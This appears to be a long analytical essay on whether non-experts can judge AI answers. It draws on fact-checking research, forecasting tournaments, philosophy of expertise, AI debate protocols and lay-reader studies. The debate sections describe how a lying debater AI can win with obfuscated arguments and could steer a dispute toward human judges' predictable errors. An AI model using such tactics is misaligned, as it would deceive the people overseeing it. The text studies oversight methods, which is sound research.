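The clause that the courts would strike out lacks an exception for deliberate wrongdoing. A lawyer notices the gap because lawyers expect such an exception, while the manager doesn't.

Telling a reviewer to ask what is missing doesn't help much, because any document leaves out almost everything, and the reviewer has to know which of those things should have been included. Omissions are harder for a non-expert to catch than false statements, which at least give them something to question or look up.

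Anyone can still notice some omissions. A contract may jump from section 4 to section 6, or refer to a schedule that nobody attached. General training also teaches people to expect a few things in many subjects. For example, someone who has studied research methods will look for a control group in a report that a treatment works. But no general course would teach someone to expect an exception for deliberate wrongdoing in a contract.

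None of the three experiments counted how many omissions people missed, so we can only infer their bearing on this point from how experts seem to work. The evidence on finding errors in general is more direct. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) mentions a study by Lucassen and Schraagen in which people who knew more about car engines were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

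An experiment by Wineburg and McGrew is some of the best evidence that skilled generalists can do as well as experts or better. They watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluate live websites. Participants said aloud what they were thinking, and they could click on anything, leave the site and search the internet.

In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two articles on bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's page had a respectable logo, an abstract, references and a doctor's name. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while half of the historians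 would not choose between them and 60% of the students chose the College. When participants' descriptions of the College were scored for quality from 0 to 2, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The fact-checkers succeeded by researching the source before reading much of the article. One left the College's page after eight seconds, searched for the organisation's name, and read its Wikipedia entry, which linked to newspaper reports about it. When he came back after a minute and twenty seconds, he saw that the article's advice not to single out any group of pupils probably referred to gay pupils, and said he would never have known this from the article alone. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs across the top of the browser to find out what others say about a source before deciding whether to trust it.

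Another task concerned an article against raising the minimum wage. The site it appeared on described itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization", but a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both. All ten fact-checkers discovered the firm, as did six of the historians and 40% of the students. One fact-checker skipped the first four search results, chose a site that tracks front groups, and followed its citation to a radio story by a reporter who had visited the institute's address and found no sign of an institute. She confirmed the claim in a little over two minutes.

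Historians question sources as part of their job, but most of them work with printed documents. Those in the study tended to judge a website without leaving it. Seven of the ten remarked on the College's references, and several said these made them trust the article more. Lateral reading evidently requires some technique as well as suspicion, since one historian who searched for the organisation behind the minimum wage site typed its name as separate words and got a page of results from the organisation itself.

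Students can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added short online lessons on fact-checkers' methods to a college nutrition course, and students read laterally more often afterwards.

Wineburg and McGrew did not choose any of their participants for knowing paediatrics or labour economics, so the study compares three groups of outsiders. It shows that a good method can make one outsider far better than another, but not that it can make an outsider as good as a paediatrician. The scores measured how well people judged the organisations, which is easier than judging whether each statement in the articles was true.

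Lateral reading depends on other people's knowledge too. The fact-checkers could expose the institute so quickly because a reporter had gone to look for its office. The sales manager has no such reporting on a clause that an AI wrote this morning. Knowing the clause's source would also help little, because the same AI writes both good and bad clauses. If the draft cites a court case or a study, however, the manager can use lateral reading to check whether the source exists and what others think of it.

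### Forecasters without a speciality

Forecasting tournaments provide a second kind of evidence for generalists. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, sponsored a contest in which university teams gathered probability forecasts on political and economic events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

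The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, taught some of its volunteers to reason about probability. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the training addressed common biases and encouraged people to use reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. For example, a forecaster estimating whether a president will lose office this year can start with how often presidents in similar countries lose office in a given year. The training also taught people to average estimates when they had more than one.

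*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that forecasting lessons lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in each of four years. If an untrained forecaster scores 0.20, a trained one would score between about 0.178 and 0.188. The gain was modest, but it carried over to questions on very different topics.

The training improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches how often they are right. Mellers and colleagues found that it also improved resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Better calibration alone might have meant only that forecasters had become more cautious, but resolution is close to the sensitivity that a reviewer needs to tell bad AI answers from good ones.

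However, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers 743 of these forecasters, describes them as above average in both intelligence and political knowledge. Within the group, those who knew more about politics tended to forecast better, so general training added to their knowledge rather than replacing it.

The project called its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have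 been around the 3rd percentile of participants.

This is probably the strongest result in favour of generalists, since it compares them with experts on questions in the experts' own fields. But the two groups spent part of the tournament trying to persuade each other, so the superforecasters could use what the experts knew. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, so specialised knowledge may not have helped anyone much on questions like these.

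On AI, both groups expected much less progress than there was.

| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

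The experts did better on all four, though they gave these outcomes only about a 25% chance on average. The superforecasters came closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while their median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Superforecasters also expected less carbon capture than the experts did, and the actual amount was lower than both forecasts. In all these cases they expected slower change than the experts, which made their forecasts more accurate on green technology but less accurate on AI.

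The gap on AI has since narrowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a generalist, explains how he forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He started with the prize rules instead of the mathematics. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, at least two years after the solution is published. Mayland therefore put the chance for 2027 at just 2%. For 2030 he said 40%, mainly because the head of Google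 DeepMind had suggested that his company was close to a solution, and Mayland had to judge how seriously to take him. Experts and superforecasters both had medians of about 20% for 2030.

Finding the two-year rule took careful reading and no mathematics. But the rules could not have told Mayland whether a proposed proof was correct.

AI systems now forecast well themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds the best of them about level with superforecasters on one benchmark. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that top human forecasters still beat individual AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus as of May 2026. Even a person who is slightly worse than the AI can be useful here, because forecasts can be averaged. If the AI says *a*, the person says *b* and the outcome is *o*, then:

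((*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*)² = ½(*a* − *o*)² + ½(*b* − *o*)² − ¼(*a* − *b*)²

The last term improves the average's score when the person and the AI disagree. The average therefore beats the AI alone whenever the person's Brier score is worse than the AI's by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the two always differ by 20 percentage points, averaging helps as long as the person's score is less than 0.02 worse. The manager and the AI can't average two contract clauses this way, so one of them has to be right about what the courts will do.

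### When experience makes an expert reliable

Experts were far ahead in chess and physics but not in forecasting. The psychologist James Shanteau offered an explanation for such differences in *Competence in Experts* (1992), which reviewed studies of many professions. Livestock judges, weather forecasters and chess masters tended to perform well, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists tended to perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference mostly to the tasks. Experts do better when they judge things rather than human behaviour, when similar problems keep coming up, and when they find out whether they were right.

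Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition and Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often good. They agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to predict what happens and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence does not show whether these conditions hold.

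Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

A weather forecaster learns by the next day whether it rained, but an expert on existential risk may wait decades to find out whether a forecast was right, and many of the events in question have never happened. Experts in such fields may know a great deal but have had little chance to learn which parts of their knowledge help them predict anything. A generalist with good habits can then forecast about as well as they do, mainly because the experts' knowledge gives them only a small advantage. The tournament doesn't show that generalists could also match experts in surgery or structural engineering,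 where the cues are more regular.

Contract law falls somewhere in between. Years may pass before anyone tests a clause in court, and most clauses never get there, so a lawyer's hunch about whether a customer will sue may be unreliable. But a lawyer can learn the rule about deliberate wrongdoing from earlier judgments or in law school, without ever having seen a clause fail. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to skill learned from experience, but much of what experts know comes from books.

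### What a generalist can judge

A generalist's chance of catching an error depends first on where the evidence is. Generalists have a good chance if the evidence is in the document itself, as with two conflicting caps, or in public records that an outsider can find and understand, as with the funding of the minimum wage site. Their chance is poor if the error is visible only to someone who can compare the document with a pattern an expert remembers, as is probably true of most serious omissions.

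How well a generalist can do without an expert also depends on whether the question is about a type of case or one particular case. A generalist who knows that software projects usually run late can conclude that an AI's plan to finish one in six weeks is optimistic, but can't tell from base rates which step will fail. A firm can therefore decide how much time to allow without an engineer, but it needs one to repair the plan.

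A third consideration is whether the reviewer learns the outcome. A manager who checks AI sales forecasts every month will see which ones came true and can get better at judging them. The same manager could approve liability clauses for ten years, never hear of a dispute, and mistake this for proof of good judgment.

One piece of AI work often contains several of these tasks. Suppose an AI writes a plan for a manager who wants to sell a medical device abroad. The manager can check that the costs add up, find out who paid for the market survey it cites, and compare the predicted sales with those of similar devices. If the plan leaves out a safety certificate that the country requires, the manager could do all of this well and still approve the plan.

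## Arguments that a layperson can or cannot judge an expert

A manager who can't tell that a plan lacks a safety certificate may still be able to judge whether its source deserves trust. Philosophers have asked when lay people can judge human experts in this way. Computer scientists have asked the related question of whether someone can verify an answer they could never have produced.

### Relying on reasons one does not have

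Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read a study on it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that such a belief can be rational even without evidence about lung cancer itself, as long as the person has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment took about 50 person-years of work on equipment and another 50 of data collection. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

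Hardwig concludes that a layperson who asks the right questions may expose an obvious quack, but not an incompetent expert who sounds plausible. A layperson may raise a devastating objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell that it is devastating. So the rational layperson raises the objection and lets the expert decide. Hardwig makes an exception for signs that the expert is lying, biased or protecting colleagues. These signs matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly.

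If Hardwig is right, a manager who doubts a clause should take the doubt to a lawyer instead of overruling the draft. Consulting a lawyer also makes sense because false alarms do far less damage when an expert makes the final decision. If the manager took the doubt back to the AI, the AI would be judging its own work.

It is also less clear what counts as a good reason to trust an AI. Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. When a lawyer approves a clause, the manager can usually assume that the lawyer has studied the relevant law, but an AI can write an equally confident draft whether or not it relied on the right rulings. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that AI can be a source of authority and trust without being an expert, and suggests that it may be both a scientific instrument and something like an expert. People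 can trust an instrument without an explanation of its results, but only after someone has tested it against known answers.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had overlooked some of what a novice can find out. Goldman imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion on the subject that would help them choose between the two. Much of what the experts say is esoteric, meaning the novice can't tell whether it is true. The novice can still consider the arguments the experts exchange, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. Some of this evidence is worth less when the expert is an AI.

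A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments may still notice whether they answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman thinks the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. They are weaker still from an AI, which answers quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right. Unanswered rebuttals may still be informative, but the manager has only one draft and no opponent to rebut it, so somebody would have to set up the exchange.

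Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they are not independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that counting the followers adds nothing. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim *H*. Their joint support for *H* is the likelihood ratio:

[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | *H* true) / P(Y agrees with X | *H* false)]

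If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. This can happen even if Y sometimes disagrees with X, and even if Y is as reliable as X.

Suppose an AI is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. The odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. If a second AI is equally accurate and makes independent errors, agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second AI instead agrees with 90% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, agreement raises the odds to only 6 to 1, or about 86%. AIs trained on similar text may well share errors, and a second answer from the same AI is closer to a repetition than to independent evidence.

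David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. This objection may matter for human followers, who could have had good grounds for choosing their guru, but a second run of the same AI has not chosen to follow the first.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. An AI can pass a professional exam too, but examiners designed the exam for people, who usually can't pass without acquiring abilities they will also use in work the exam doesn't cover. An AI may be able to pass without those abilities. McPeck's point about the climber who reached the summit by helicopter applies here, since a pass shows that the AI answered the questions but not what else it can do.

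An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. In a study of cancer drug research that Goldman cites, 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI earns no fee for its advice, but the company that trained it may profit if users like the answers. Rival AIs could share this bias, and Goldman warns that a novice will struggle to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

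Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can sometimes check it without knowing the subject, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be obvious to anyone later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs again after the repair.

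Track records work well for judging AI, in some ways better than for judging people, because testers can put thousands of questions to the same system. But the record has to come from work similar to the work being judged, and a new version of the AI may perform differently. Someone also has to find out which answers were right, and that is rarely possible for contract clauses that no court has examined.

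Most of this evidence is about the source, so, like lateral reading, it can't show the manager which clauses to reject when one AI writes both good and bad ones. It can help the manager decide whether to use the AI at all. Of this evidence, only rebuttals and disagreement between AIs vary from one answer to the next.

Other philosophers are less hopeful than Goldman. In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes that novices should stop trying to settle disputes between experts.

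### Whether to think for oneself

Michael Huemer (2005) argues in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* that laypeople are often better off not weighing the evidence on a public controversy themselves. They can instead adopt the view of most experts, which Huemer calls credulity, or suspend judgment. If they think it through and agree with an expert consensus, they have gained nothing over credulity. If they disagree, they are probably wrong, because the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. If the experts are divided, laypeople have little reason to trust whatever conclusion they reach on their own.

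Huemer imagines a student who has taken a critical thinking course, studied a difficult question in moral philosophy and reached a conclusion. Few professors would adopt the conclusion just because the student had reached it. If the student's reasoning isn't reliable enough for a professor to trust, it is hard to see why the student should trust it.

Huemer answers the objection that people can consider the experts' views and the evidence together. He argues that a layperson's own impression should then count for very little, and that people tend to give it too much weight.

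Anand Vaidya (2013), in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that credulity itself takes critical thinking, because a person has to work out who the relevant experts are and what most of them believe. Vaidya adds that a novice may think of a counterexample that an experienced theorist never considered. *Critical thinking and epistemic responsibility* (2013) objects that critical thinkers don't reject all reliance on authority. These replies show that Huemer defined critical thinking narrowly, but they don't show that a layperson who disagrees with the experts is likely to be right. An expert still has to assess a novice's counterexample, as Hardwig would point out.

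For oversight, a better reply is that the manager's opinion can help show which of an AI's answers a lawyer should see, even if the manager shouldn't overrule the AI. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of two-option questions, the manager is right about 60%, and their errors are independent. If the manager always follows their own judgment, accuracy falls to 60%, as Huemer would predict. Even when the two disagree, the AI is right about 73% of the time, so the manager shouldn't overrule it. But the AI is wrong in about 27% of those cases, compared with only 14% of the cases where they agree.

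Huemer allows that people may have to think for themselves when no expert has discussed a matter, or when they have evidence that the experts are too biased to reason well. No expert has discussed the clause that an AI wrote this morning, but the manager can still defer to the AI, so Huemer's argument applies whenever the AI is more reliable than the manager.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

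The manager has a better chance of judging the answer if it comes with something they can check. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. A person who tries each prime number in turn needs 24 divisions to find that 89 works, but checking the answer "89 and 97" takes only one multiplication. As the numbers grow, finding the factors becomes far harder than checking them. A computer can multiply two very large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast general method for recovering them from their product, and the RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty.

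Similarly, someone who could never have solved a sudoku can check a completed one in a few minutes. They have to confirm that the original clues are still in place and that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. This requires knowing the rules, but that is far less than a solver needs to know.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares this gap to the one between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. Computers can now check mathematical proofs on the same principle.

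A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short way to prove that one has no solution. Oversight often involves claims like the second, that something doesn't exist. Someone can show that a contract contradicts itself by pointing to the two conflicting sentences, but they can't point to anything comparable to show that it contains nothing a court would strike out.

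Diagnosis has the same problem. Suppose an AI concludes that a patient's chest pain is heartburn and not a heart problem. The patient can check that the AI copied the blood results correctly, but the conclusion depends on how the symptoms and test results fit together, how common each illness is, and which alternatives the AI has ruled out. Even if the patient recovers after taking an antacid, the pain may have gone away by itself. Goldman's test of a successful repair works best when people can compare treated cases with untreated ones, and a single patient can't provide that comparison.

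### How debate narrows a dispute

Irving and colleagues propose checking claims like these by having two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Each AI tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of these points. The judge also doesn't have to compare every destination, because if a better place existed, the opponent could win by naming it.

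Debate can also break up a calculation that is too large for the judge. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for separate counts for 1–50 and 51–100. These have to add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split it again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count of primes | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
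| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

*One way the debate could go. The judge does not see the last column.*

After seven splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 99 is prime, which the judge can disprove by dividing 99 by 3. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether one number is prime. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 splits.

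In theory, a debate between two AIs lets a judge settle much harder questions than checking a single AI's answer would. When one AI gives an answer *x* to a question *q*, the judge only needs to check that *x* is good. When a second AI can reply with *y*, the first wins only if some *x* survives every possible *y*. Each further turn allows harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and enough turns, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy, not a forecast for real AIs and human judges.

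The researchers also tested debate with programs in all three roles. Two debaters argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. But the researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few pixels, so it was closer to an expert who has seen part of the evidence than to a layperson who has seen all of it.

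### Flaws that neither side can locate

The 2018 theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real AIs don't, and this creates a problem called obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits the researcher Beth Barnes with identifying the problem and reports that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

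Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. Both AIs can use a quick test, Miller-Rabin, to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and that would take far too long. If Bob picks a range at random, Alice will probably be right about it and win.

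Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so even an AI that could read all of Alice's computations would not find it there. To the judge, the debate looks the same as one in which Alice is right. So even if a capable opponent finds no faulty step in a long argument, the judge can't conclude that the argument is sound.

One way to avoid the problem is to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an honest debater with limited computing power can win when the argument is written out this way. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a programming AI would then have to document every part of its code in advance, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

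Their own protocol changes Bob's task. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each one is true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She must break that subclaim down too, and the process repeats until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge. At each stage, Alice gains if Bob's estimate was off in the direction she named and loses if it was off in the other.

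Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. Bob can say that one of them is certainly false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, she gains nothing. In the older kind of debate, Bob would have had to guess which subclaim to attack and would have lost nine times in ten.

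Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not too much more computing power than Alice, can always find estimates that Alice can hardly profit from disputing on average. The proof starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them wherever Alice could detect an error, until she could detect no sizeable ones. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

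An honest Alice can also win, but only under two further conditions: she must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. More precisely, if each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ should be small.

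Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies to remove that majority. If the critic picked them at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being wrong and the majority would be certain to disappear, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. An argument with ten essential steps fails if one step is wrong. If exactly one is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 1/0.10, or 10.

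The number of debates needed to give training a clear signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug studies and 1,000 for the ten-step argument. Alice can't avoid the problem by using many subclaims in each round, because each extra one multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight.

Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check them instead. They expect legal arguments to be stable because such arguments combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. That seems right for a dispute about what two companies intended, but a liability clause may have to meet all of several conditions. With five conditions, ρ is only 5, which may be manageable. However, a claim that a whole contract is sound could depend on hundreds of conditions.

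The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is the safer kind of error, but an honest AI may be unable to convince anyone of something true. The guarantee applies only to average results over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular case wrong. The work is theoretical so far. In July 2026, the researchers corrected the definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

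### What the judge still has to know

All these results assume that the judge gets the last step right. In their proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle that always answers correctly, and they leave systematic human errors for later research. Such errors are a serious problem because an AI that gains from winning could steer the dispute towards points on which people are predictably wrong.

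How much a judge must know for the last step depends on the question the dispute narrows to. In one example, a disagreement about a large piece of software narrows to which version of a library is running. The judge needs to know how to look up the version, but doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

Irving and colleagues consider a harder case, a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Suppose both AIs accept that objects of a certain kind are unique, and that the object in question is of that kind. If one AI denies that this object is unique, the judge can see the inconsistency without knowing what the object is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and admit that one AI might include a statement that sounds logical but isn't. They also note that experts often reason with concepts they can't reduce to explicit rules, in which case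 the debate may never reach a step that an outsider can check. Only experiments with human judges can show how often people judge such debates correctly.

A debate could reveal an omission that the sales manager would otherwise miss. If one AI says that courts strike out any liability cap that covers deliberate wrongdoing, and the other agrees but says that the clause makes an exception for it, the manager can read the clause and see that there is no exception. But the second AI might instead argue that a recent ruling changed the law. The manager could confirm that the ruling exists and perhaps find the relevant paragraph. Whether the ruling applies to this contract may depend on how courts distinguish one case from another, which is much of what law school teaches.

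## How well lay people and experts judge AI answers unaided

Most people who use AI read one answer and decide whether to believe it, without a second AI to critique it. Researchers have measured how well people do this in medicine, law and science.

### Medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had the language model GPT-3 answer them also. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were classed as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

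The researchers then put together 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten of these without knowing who wrote them.

| Who wrote the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trust (1–5) | How well readers felt they understood it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |
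| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |

If we treat the low-accuracy answers as errors, these readers had a catch rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A reviewer with these rates does better than deferring to the AI only if the AI is right less than about 72% of the time and the reviewer can replace a rejected answer with a correct one. The readers were harsher on the doctors, rejecting 19% of their answers.

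One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The AI said it might, but without any guarantee. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and the treatment is to drain it through a tube. A reader who doesn't know this has no reason to object to the AI's cautious answer.

The catch rate of 13% may understate how well the readers judged, because they may have been right to accept some of the answers that counted as errors. The "low-accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians had marked "maybe", which made them doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. When three of them rated the doctors' answers too, they scored the AI much lower than the doctors on accuracy. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the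 source and found no significant difference between the doctors and the AI.

The participants only imagined being patients, and they could not ask follow-up questions. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested a more realistic situation in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some people could talk to one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

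When given the descriptions directly, the chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and the right course of action in 56%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and the right course of action in less than 45%, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out details the chatbot needed. The chatbots also named relevant conditions that users didn't include in their final answers, which suggests the users couldn't tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

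The Oxford trial measured the whole exchange between laypeople and the AI, so it doesn't show how often laypeople catch the AI's errors. But it does show that an AI's score on medical questions is a poor predictor of how well a layperson will do with its help.

### Legal advice

The sales manager's situation is closer to an experiment on legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from an internet forum. ChatGPT answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the ones in their own specialism. Participants read nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

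Fifty people who did not know the source rated the AI's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' advice 6.74. With 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally.

In a further experiment, 110 people tried to tell which advice came from a lawyer and did slightly better than chance. Given one random text of each kind, a typical participant would rate the lawyer's as more likely to come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure, called the AUC, measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of thing, regardless of which answer they lean towards. Participants in the medical study did no better than chance at the same task, yet were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

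Nobody in the legal study checked whether the advice was correct, so the participants may sometimes have been right to prefer the AI. The lawyers were also writing one-paragraph summaries, which they rarely do for clients. However, one pair of answers shows what a layperson could miss. A homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. The AI advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area. The AI didn't question the homeowner's assumption that the council was entitled to refuse, so a reader who shared that assumption would have found its answer sensible.

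### The gap between confidence and accuracy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate the chance that an AI's answer was correct, rather than say whether they liked it. Participants saw each question with the AI's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, most of them on subjects the participants had not studied, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

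When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Users normally never see these probabilities, but researchers can read them as a measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used two measures to compare this confidence with people's confidence in the model's answers. The calibration gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence match the model's actual accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

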